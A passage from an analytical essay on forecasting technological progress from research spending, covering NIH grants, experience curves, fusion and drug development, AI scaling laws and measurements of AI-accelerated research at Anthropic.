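Azoulay and colleagues found such an accident in the rules of the NIH. Around 180 committees, each specialising in a scientific topic, score the grant applications. The money comes from 27 institutes and centres, most of which specialise in a disease or part of the body. Each must fund its applications in order until its budget runs out. The order depends on how an application ranked within its own committee, so the third-best proposal from a strong committee has no advantage over the third-best from a weak one.

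As a result, some topics get more money than others for reasons that have little to do with quality. In the study's invented example, two topics in cancer research, cell signalling and tumour physiology, each have five applications close to the cut-off, with the same average scores, and each application is for $2 million. If chance alone decided, each topic would get $5 million on average. Tumour physiology gets three grants and cell signalling gets two, so tumour physiology receives $1 million more than that average and cell signalling $1 million less.

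Azoulay and colleagues calculated these windfalls from the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off, using data on 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005. They then counted later patents by companies, including patents that drew on similar research without citing any NIH-funded work. If public money had merely replaced private money, this total would not have risen.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for. The average research area received about $41 million a year and had about 25 related patents, so at those averages, 25 percent more money bought about 11 percent more patents. This elasticity of a little under one half isn't an estimate of λ, because the NIH paid for only 28 percent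 of American medical research in 2008, and companies may have adjusted their own spending in response. The estimate also comes from grant applications that narrowly won or missed funding, and a much larger budget increase might produce fewer patents per dollar.

Single grants had very uneven results. The average grant was about $1.6 million, with a standard deviation 1.4 times as large. Company patents citing the resulting research averaged 0.43 per grant, with a standard deviation of 2.36, or 5.5 times the average. Differences in grant size therefore explain only a small part of the spread. Patent counts varied less for a whole research area in a single year, which typically included about eleven grants. Their standard deviation was 1.5 times the average, and some of that remaining spread reflects differences in the areas' budgets.

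Results also differed widely between institutes. About 15 years after funding, more than 60 percent of grants from the institute for allergy and infectious diseases had produced research that a patent cited, compared with 20 percent of grants from the institute for mental health. Azoulay and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking of how well the institutes spend their money, since some fields are harder and some institutes fund more basic research. But forecasters can't see these differences in a budget, and the differences are larger than the effect of any likely change in the budget.

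Patents also don't necessarily lead to cures. Even after twenty years, less than 5 percent of grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug. The delay between grant and patent also shortened. Of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985, 20 percent had contributed to a patent within ten years. For those awarded between 1991 and 1995, the share was on course to reach almost 40 percent, perhaps because the NIH had pushed for more practical research or because companies had started to patent at an earlier stage. A forecast based on the earlier group's delay would have predicted the later group's patents too late.

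### Energy grants that some states matched

The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small companies, and some states add their own money to every federal grant a local company wins. The companies don't compete again for the state's share, so two similar companies with the same federal grant may receive different totals because they are in different states. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, used these differences to isolate the effect of the money. In an earlier version of the paper, described in the National Academies' *Appendix C Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, they matched the wording of the department's calls for proposals with classes of patents to see which technologies the extra money was meant to advance.

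For every patent that the grant recipients produced, other inventors produced three more, so counting only the recipients' patents would miss three quarters of the programme's effect on patenting. About 60 percent of these additional patents came from the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from those the department had targeted. Cohen et al. (2026) still cite such spillovers as a reason to regard the programme as part of a national system of energy research rather than just a set of grants to single companies.

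The spillovers help a government that wants more invention of any kind, but they make it harder to forecast a particular technology. Summarizing their earlier work, Lanahan and Myers report that an extra patent in a chosen technology costs much more to bring about than an extra patent anywhere. A forecaster who counts only the money aimed at solar cells will miss advances that reach solar cells from other fields, and will overestimate the solar budget's effect on solar cells.

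### Research for the Second World War

During the Second World War the US government suddenly spent large sums on research into radar, explosives, medicine and other military needs. A new civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, signed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities. *America, Jump-Started* (Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, 2023) compares places and technologies that received a lot of this money with others that received little, and tracks their patents over decades.

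The areas with more wartime research pulled ahead and were still ahead in the 1970s, long after the agency had closed. They also gained more new high-technology companies and more jobs in those industries. American invention as a whole shifted towards the technologies the agency had funded.

The agency chose projects to win the war, not simply for their commercial prospects after it. But it wanted results quickly, so it gave contracts to places with capable scientists, who might have done well after the war anyway. The comparison with earlier patents helps separate the effect of the funding from that of the scientists' ability, but less cleanly than the NIH cut-offs do.

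The idea production function would not have predicted such a lasting lead. If a country doubles its researchers for five years and then returns to the old number, the example's values put technology 3.9 percent ahead when the programme ends but only 1.8 percent ahead 25 years later, because the country has just found some ideas earlier. Gross and Sampat attribute the lasting lead to researchers, companies and suppliers gathering where the money had been and then attracting others. Some of those people would otherwise have worked elsewhere, so the gain to a funded county overstates the gain to the country. The contracts of 1943 would have been a better guide to where American electronics would flourish in 1965 than the research budgets of 1964 alone.

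## Falling costs and stalled fields outside AI

Forecasters can also ignore research budgets and extrapolate from a technology's past costs. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Economists call this Wright's law and have applied it to many other products. They also use a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of production. The percentage differs between technologies.

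Wright's law implies that more effort brings faster progress, because it ties progress to cumulative production, a rough measure of the effort that has gone into a technology. Under Moore's law, progress depends only on time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year in the records, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on annual production did worse over short periods. Another, which combined Wright's and Moore's laws, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

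All the formulas made large errors even over short periods, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

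Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They assumed that each year's change in cost is a constant trend plus a random shock, and that later years don't undo the shock. Let K be the typical size of a shock, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ the number of years ahead. The average squared error, measured on the logarithm of cost, is then approximately

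K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it exceeds the first when the forecast covers a longer period than the past data.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Once they allowed for this, the model fitted well. They found little evidence that the errors were heavy-tailed. Trends sometimes broke, but not so often or so badly that past records became useless, which supports Christiano's view of what is typical.

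Technologies that improved faster were also harder to forecast. The cost of milk fell by about 2 percent a year, with shocks of about 2 percent, while the cost of transistors fell by 39 percent a year, with shocks of roughly 25 percent. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by 57 percent a year, and a typical shock could more than double or more than halve it relative to the trend. Across the fast-improving technologies, a typical shock was a little over three quarters of the average yearly gain. Faster progress was therefore no smoother and not much rougher relative to its pace, but the absolute errors were much bigger.

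Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies from the test because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, among them crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. This is an important weakness, because somebody forecasting at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The cost of American nuclear power doubled or tripled, and for several decades expert forecasts of it were too low by about a factor of three.

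### A forecast for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond also made a forecast that we can now check. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and the price had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, with random yearly shocks of about 15 percent. The middle forecast for 2025 is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 12), or about $0.25. With 33 past yearly changes, the simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.61 on the logarithmic scale. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises this to 0.82. Two standard deviations are then a factor of about five in either direction, so the 95 percent range is $0.05 to $1.27.

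| | Price per watt in 2013 dollars |
|---|---|
| Actual price in 2013 | $0.82 |
| Forecast for 2025, middle | $0.25 |
| Forecast for 2025, 95 percent range | $0.05 to $1.27 |
| Wright's law for 2025, with production known | About $0.22 |
| Actual world price, end of 2025 | About $0.065 |

ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's yearly technology roadmap, puts the actual average module price at $0.09 in 2025 dollars. That is within the forecast range but only about a quarter of the middle forecast. Under the model, a price that low had about a 5 percent chance. Prices had fallen by about 19 percent a year instead of 10. At the old rate, they would not have dropped this low until about 2038.

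Knowing how many solar modules the world would build would not have helped much. The world had about 140 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2013 and, according to ITRPV, 2,844 at the end of 2025, or about four and a third doublings. ITRPV estimates that the price has fallen by 26 percent per doubling since 1976, and Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* puts the figure at 26.7 percent. At 26 percent per doubling, the price would have fallen to about $0.22, still more than three times the actual price. This test favors Wright's law, because the 26 percent was estimated from data that include the years being forecast.

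Part of the gap probably reflects a glut rather than better technology. By the end of 2025, manufacturers could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year but shipped only 706. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that this overcapacity pushed Chinese companies to sell modules near or even below cost. Investors had crowded into a valuable field, much as Christiano would expect, and drove the price lower than technical progress alone would have. In the United States, which has import tariffs, the median price of a locally assembled module was about $0.30 in July 2026 (PV Tech, *ITRPV 2026*, 2026), or roughly $0.21 in 2013 dollars, which is almost exactly the middle forecast for that year.

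Cheap modules also matter less than they used to. Dardour and colleagues found that modules and inverters made up only about 35 percent of the cost of installing a large solar plant in 2025. The rest goes on things like mounting, wiring, labour and permits, so even a perfect forecast of module prices would not predict most of a plant's cost.

### Whether production makes things cheaper

If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 26 percent, the cost falls by 9.6 percent a year. A law that ties cost to production and one that ties it to time would then fit the record equally well. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of their technologies, which is why the two laws performed so similarly. They would have needed more cases in which production slowed down or sped up to tell the laws apart.

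Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached much the same conclusion with 51 products. They also assumed that the forecaster already knew future production, which nobody does. For an ordinary forecast of the cost in a given year, they consider Moore's law just as good and more convenient. Wright's law is more useful to a government that wants to predict the effect of subsidising production, but only if production causes costs to fall.

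Production may not be the whole cause of falling costs. Cheaper products sell better, so falling costs also raise production. Companies that expect to sell a lot may also spend more on research, so high production may partly reflect research effort. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee showing that some technologies improved a great deal while hardly anyone was producing them. A planner who orders a million unneeded batteries might therefore lower costs less than the curve implies.

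### Predicting improvement from patents

Even if more effort speeds up a given technology, differences in effort may not explain why transistors improve so much faster than milk. Benson and Magee looked for an explanation in patents in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (2015). They measured how fast performance improved in 28 technologies and collected the US patents for each. The rates of improvement ranged from 3 to 65 percent a year, and the number of patents from 154 to almost 150,000.

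| Feature of a technology's patents | Correlation with rate of improvement |
|---|---|
| Citations each patent receives within three years | 0.76 |
| Average age of the patents they cite | −0.59 |
| Average year of publication | 0.54 |
| Number of patents | 0.33 |
| Share of citations that go to scientific literature | 0.20 |

Benson and Magee measured effort by the number of patents, which did not reliably predict improvement. How often other inventors cited a patent within three years was a much better predictor, accounting for more than half of the variation in improvement rates by itself. Adding the average year of publication raised this to 64 percent. Benson and Magee calculated that even a perfect theory could explain only about 80 to 84 percent, because the rates of improvement are hard to measure.

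*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) extended this approach to 97 percent of American patents. Here too, the predictor is a patent's centrality in the citation network, meaning how many of the chains of citations between other patents pass through it. The estimated rates don't depend much on how many patents a technology has. They range from 1.9 percent a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8 percent for some network software.

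Most of these rates are extrapolations. The dataset *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* contains measured performance for only 30 technologies, though the researchers tried to find as many as they could. The highest estimate is more than three times the fastest rate Benson and Magee measured.

These findings are only limited evidence against forecasting progress from effort. With only 28 technologies, the true correlation between the number of patents and the rate of improvement could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. The count also adds up 37 years of patents, so an old field with a few patents each year can have the same total as a new field with many. Fields also differ in how quickly their ideas get harder to find, which the idea production function treats separately from the number of researchers. Doubling the effort on milking machines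 might well make them improve faster without ever making them improve as fast as transistors.

Early citations are also partly a consequence of fast progress, since inventors in a fast-moving field cite recent work. Benson and Magee warn against concluding that citations cause improvement. Citations can still help a forecaster without causing it, and the best measures still worked when Benson and Magee used only patents from up to twelve years earlier. But the method only works once people have patented and cited the ideas, so it can't help with a technology nobody has started on.

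### Controlled fusion

A fusion reactor would produce electricity by joining light atomic nuclei at around 100 million degrees. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration estimated how soon a reactor might be operating under different levels of funding. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* sets out five schedules, called Logics.

| Schedule | Funding | First demonstration reactor |
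|---|---|---|
| Logic I | An arbitrary level of basic research | Possibly never |
| Logic II | Growing, but new projects wait for money | Early 21st century |
| Logic III | Ample within reason | 1998 |
| Logic IV | Money is a secondary constraint | Early to mid-1990s |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request met immediately | About 1990 |

ERDA estimated a total cost of about $15 billion in 1978 dollars, or roughly $75 billion today, for a reactor that would start up between 1993 and 2005. Few forecasters have tied spending to dates so explicitly. But the dates also depended on results in physics and engineering, and ERDA acknowledged that more pessimistic assumptions about those results would change the dates substantially. It couldn't determine whether the faster schedules were riskier overall, because they meant starting projects before earlier results were in, but their larger budgets paid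 for more backup work.

No demonstration reactor started up on any of these dates. The usual explanation is a lack of funding. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the planning task force, later wrote that fusion had been ready for engineering development for more than 20 years, and blamed a "weak-willed government" that would neither fund nor manage the programme properly. Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* calls the 1970s a golden age of large budget increases, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to speed up fusion engineering. But Congress did not keep up the spending that the faster schedules required, and in 1996 it cut the programme by about a third.

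Dean's reply is a good defence against the charge that physicists spent the money and failed to deliver. The funding they got was closer to Logic I, under which ERDA had warned that a practical system might never be built. But his reply does not show that the dates given for the other Logics were realistic. The people who estimated the cost would also have spent the money, and their estimate remains untested because nobody has funded the work at that level.

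Some evidence suggests that engineering problems would have caused delays anyway. ERDA estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort, and Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union were also planning large machines. None of them built a demonstration reactor either, though their budgets were also limited. ITER, an international experimental reactor in France that is not meant to generate electricity, was supposed to start operating in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034, partly because of defects in major components.

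A lack of alternative designs seems a less likely explanation. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 1979 that the government was pushing the leading fusion designs as quickly as possible while maintaining "vigorous backup efforts". The leading design for magnetic fusion was the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnets to hold the hot fuel in place.

Too little money probably made the 1998 date impossible, and the date was probably optimistic to begin with, though we can't tell how optimistic. The budget was the hardest thing for a forecaster in 1976 to predict. Oil was expensive and Congress was enthusiastic, so Logic III would have been a reasonable guess.

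### Alzheimer's disease

Drug development for Alzheimer's disease has a poor record despite strong interest. Tens of millions of people have the disease, and a drug that stopped it would be very profitable. Researchers tested 244 drugs for it in clinical trials between 2002 and 2012. In 2014 the neurologist Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues found that only one of them, memantine, had been approved, and it eases symptoms without stopping the disease. Cummings and others later estimated that companies had spent $42.5 billion on clinical development of Alzheimer's drugs since 1995.

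In 2012 the US government set a goal of preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's by 2025. The NIH's yearly spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias then rose from around $500 million to more than $3.5 billion, a far larger increase than most fields ever get.

The goal was not met. American regulators gave full approval to lecanemab in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024. Both are antibodies that clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In lecanemab's main trial, patients who took it declined 27 percent less over 18 months than those who took a placebo. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients or their families would notice it. Both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain.

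The most popular explanation is that researchers concentrated on one idea. Since the early 1990s many of them have believed that the build-up of amyloid starts the disease, and companies tried one amyloid drug after another. Crowding onto the same topics is common in large fields, and here it may have been expensive. If the 244 drugs had each had an independent 10 percent chance of success, about normal for drugs entering clinical trials, the chance of at most one success would have been about two in ten billion. Some of the drugs were still in trials when Cummings and colleagues counted, but that can't account for such a poor result. Either Alzheimer's drugs had a much lower chance of success than most, or many of them failed for the same reasons.

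The two drugs that slow the disease both remove amyloid, though, so the amyloid hypothesis was not simply wrong. Some of the earlier trials may have failed because they treated patients too late or used drugs that removed too little amyloid. Others enrolled people who had no amyloid build-up, because doctors had no routine way to detect it in living patients. Better brain scans later solved this problem for every company at once. Like a shared belief, this shared obstacle meant that the trials were not independent attempts.

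Trying a wider variety of treatments is not certain to help either. In November 2025, semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that works differently, failed to slow Alzheimer's in two large trials. The biology may just be hard, and because the disease progresses slowly, each treatment takes years to test.

### The cost of new drugs

The drug industry as a whole also had poor returns on its research. In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. By 2010 a dollar bought about one eightieth as many new drugs as in 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling the "Moore" in Moore's law backwards.

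Anyone forecasting from the drug industry's tools would have expected drug discovery to get cheaper. Chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many compounds a year, and DNA sequencing was among the fastest-improving technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied. Scannell and colleagues suggested that these tools may have made the wrong step cheaper. If the hard part is finding a biological target that matters in patients, testing many compounds against a poorly chosen target doesn't help much.

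They put more weight on some other causes. A new drug has to compete with every good drug that came before it, most of them now cheap generics, so the standard it must meet keeps rising. They compared this to a music business in which new songs have to be better than the Beatles and old Beatles records are free. Regulators also became stricter after each safety scandal and seldom relaxed the rules again. Companies racing each other tended to add staff and money whether or not it helped.

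These explanations are hard to separate because the problems they describe all got worse over the same decades. But unlike a general shortage of ideas, competition from old drugs should leave research more productive where there are no good treatments yet, as with many rare diseases and some cancers.

A 2020 follow-up study, co-written by Scannell, found that the decline in drug research productivity had stopped around 2010 and begun to reverse. Regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. The study attributed the reversal to better information about the causes of disease, especially from genetics, a shift towards rare diseases, and more flexible regulators. In these figures, a drug for a rare disease counts the same as one for millions of patients.

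For most of this period, a forecaster could have predicted the number of new drugs well by ignoring spending and assuming that companies would release about as many as the year before. Extending the decline in drugs per research dollar would also have worked for decades. But in 2010, just as the trend turned upwards, that method implied that a research dollar would produce half as many drugs by 2019.

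## How inputs to AI research relate to results

Unlike drug companies, AI developers can partly calculate in advance what another billion dollars of research will produce. Money buys computing power, and developers can use scaling laws to predict how far more computing power will lower a model's error. It is much harder to predict how useful the resulting model will be, or how quickly researchers will find ways to get more out of the same computing power.

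### From money to computing power

For most of the computer age, computing power grew more because hardware got cheaper than because people spent more on it. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) estimated the total computing power of privately owned computers in the United States and found that almost all of its growth came from cheaper hardware.

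Budgets now matter more in AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years, cheaper hardware accounts for only about a 1.4-fold increase each year, and developers have to get the rest by spending more or training for longer.

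Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues cite a higher figure, 3.3-fold a year, for the world's total stock of AI chips. The stock can grow faster than sales for a while because it still reflects the earlier boom, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had risen 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow too.

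### From computing power to error

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fits this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even in a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so developers with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text.

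DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs about as much computing power to train, but its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. DeepMind trained this smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Many developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used.

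The formula also implies diminishing returns. With ten times Chinchilla's computing power, split evenly between model size and training text, the predicted loss falls to 1.86, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.81. Each tenfold increase removes about 29 percent of the remaining avoidable error.

Small differences in the fit matter a lot when extrapolating that far. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a graph in DeepMind's paper and fitted the formula again. They put the unavoidable loss at 1.82. The two versions of the formula predict losses for Chinchilla that differ by only about 0.04. But the original predicts that a hundredfold increase in computing power would bring a model's loss slightly below 1.82, which is impossible under the new version.

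The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a forecast. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and fitted a curve to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on some of its own code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI's prediction is about as good as technological forecasting gets, and it supports the idea that progress in a heavily funded field can follow its inputs closely. But OpenAI was predicting the result of a method it had already chosen. A scaling law for one method can't predict when somebody will find a better one, such as the transformer.

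### From error to useful abilities

The loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so it tends to fall smoothly as a model learns many small things. A useful task may depend on only a few of those tokens and require the model to get all of them right. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the task in about 0.5 percent of attempts. If its accuracy per step rises to 99 percent, it will succeed in about 61 percent of attempts, and if it rises to 99.9 percent, it will succeed in about 95 percent.

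Someone who knew the number of steps and the accuracy per step could predict this rise, but forecasters rarely know how the loss translates into accuracy on the steps that matter, or whether the model can recover from its mistakes.

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, using results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was good overall, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. On another test, which asked whether someone had made a sensible bet, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones because they increasingly judged the decision by how the bet turned out. GPT-4 reversed this trend and did very well, so a forecast that extended the earlier results would have got the direction wrong.

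*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) found that performance on practical tasks followed a predictable curve in only 39 percent of the cases it examined. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up, such as using a different text to measure the loss, could alter the pattern.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Chinchilla and the GPT-4 forecast date from a period when developers got most of their gains from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let models work on a problem for longer before answering, and the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover the effect of either change.

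Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025) took a first large step towards a replacement in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. In experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, success rates followed an S-shaped curve, which levelled off at different heights for different training methods. With a stable method, they predicted the result of a 100,000-processor-hour run from its early part. The forecast was again for one method, but this time it was of success at solving problems, which is closer to what users want.

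Commercial developers keep most such results to themselves. Cunningham and colleagues still treat Chinchilla as the basic public model of training, and note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. They also cite an estimate that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and unreleased models. A scaling law describes the final run, so it leaves out most of the computing that researchers use to decide what goes into that run.

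### An index of the whole field

Douglas and Verstyuk compared the inputs and outputs of AI research as a whole. They collected results from the website Papers With Code for 8,858 pairs of task and dataset, such as translating a standard set of sentences from English into German. Their index of progress rises with the size of each improvement on the state of the art, and gives more weight to pairs on which many teams have reported results. It also depends on the number of new records relative to the number of pairs researchers added in the past year.

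They then modelled output as

Y = A × K^0.20 × L^0.80,

where K is computing power, L is the number of people and A sets the scale. Unlike the idea production function, this formula relates inputs to the level of output, and doesn't say how much harder the next idea is to find. Doubling computing power alone raises output by 15 percent, while doubling the number of people raises it by 74 percent.

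Douglas and Verstyuk took the 0.20 weight for computing from data on American companies in scientific research and development, not from AI data. In a competitive market, a company that chooses its inputs well spends on each one in proportion to its weight in the formula. These companies paid their employees about 80 percent of the value they added, and Douglas and Verstyuk assigned the remaining 20 percent to computing. Fixing the weight in advance was sensible because, with so few years of data, they could have made almost any weight fit. Money also follows promising research, so an estimate based on the inputs themselves would be biased.

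| Measure of output | Yearly observations | Share of variation the model accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 25 | 93% |
| AI papers | 26 | 88% |
| Chess program ratings | 22 | 79% |
| Index of AI benchmarks | 14 | 73% |
| Predicting text (one benchmark) | 9 | 71% |
| Recognising images (one benchmark) | 12 | 66% |

These figures overstate the evidence for the model. As with Wright's and Moore's laws, series that rise steadily match well whatever the cause, and 14 observations are too few to show whether output slowed down or sped up when the inputs did.

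The benchmark measures also improved faster than the model predicts. With a weight of 0.20, results should double every ten years if computing power doubles every two years and staff numbers stay the same. Papers and patents doubled at about that rate, but the benchmark measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that the problem lies in their data on computing power. The data cover all computers in the United States, and they assumed that AI has always used the same share of them. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3 percent of American spending on computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022, so AI's share must have grown a lot. They cite another estimate that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every six months in that period. Dividing six months by 0.20 gives a doubling time of 2.5 years, close to that of the benchmarks.

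That explanation is plausible, but it relies on choosing a new input after seeing the result. The other data are rough too. The staff figures count American computer scientists and systems analysts, most of whom don't work on AI, while researchers worldwide contribute to the benchmarks. Only 1,106 of the 8,858 pairs have ten or more results, so the index partly reflects how many new tests people create.

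The 0.80 weight on people looks doubtful for today's leading developers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. By Douglas and Verstyuk's own rule, the weight would then be about 0.33. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses weights that Ryan Greenblatt proposed, which lie between these two values.

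| Source of the weights | Weight on computing | Effect of doubling computing | Effect of doubling people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payrolls of US research companies | 0.20 | +15% | +74% |
| Greenblatt's model | 0.45 | +37% | +46% |
| Cost of developing frontier models | 0.67 | +59% | +26% |

The rows measure slightly different outputs, since Greenblatt's model is about the speed of software progress. Still, a forecaster who expects one input to grow much faster than the other will get very different forecasts depending on which row they use.

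### Returns to research on algorithms

Other economists have applied the idea production function to AI itself. In *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Besiroglu studied subfields including computer vision and language processing, and estimated that research productivity was falling by 4 to 26 percent a year. At those rates, a researcher's contribution halves in between a little over two years and 17 years. Performance on AI benchmarks still improved quickly because the number of researchers was growing so fast.

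The data on the chess program Stockfish are cleaner. Volunteers develop it in public and test each proposed change over thousands of games, leaving good records of how much they tried and how much stronger the program became. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho used Stockfish as a case study and estimated the ratio λ/β, which determines the long-run gain from more research, at about 0.8, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1. At 0.8, doubling the research effort eventually makes the software about 1.7 times as efficient. Doubling research effort across the whole American economy raises its technology by only about a quarter.

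Whether the ratio is above or below 1 matters a great deal if software ever does its own research. Above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, so if effort then rose in proportion to efficiency, each round of improvement would be faster than the one before. Below 1, each round would be slower. The estimate of about 0.8 is too imprecise to rule out 1, so it doesn't settle which would happen. It also comes from a chess program, which is much narrower than a language model.

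For language models, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort and get a ratio of about 1, because they take both to be tripling every year. But the estimates of efficiency growth that they review range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort is tripling every year, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

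### When AI does the research

All of these estimates count only human researchers. A company that uses AI agents to write code and run experiments can increase its research effort without hiring anyone, and a headcount would not show the increase. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial of this effect. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Some used Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, while others used the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it worked 1.8 times as fast.

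We can't infer how much more research a company gets done from speed on one well-defined task, and the broader measures give different results. Technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic staff reported about 4 times. Anthropic's engineers were each adding eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

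The number of AI systems doing research work is much less stable than the number of employees. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither a staff list nor a figure for the company's total computing power would have shown that change. A forecaster would need to combine people, the computing power that runs AI researchers, and the computing power that runs their experiments to measure effort properly.

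### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure how much AI had sped up research across a whole company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

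Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's figures.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
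| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

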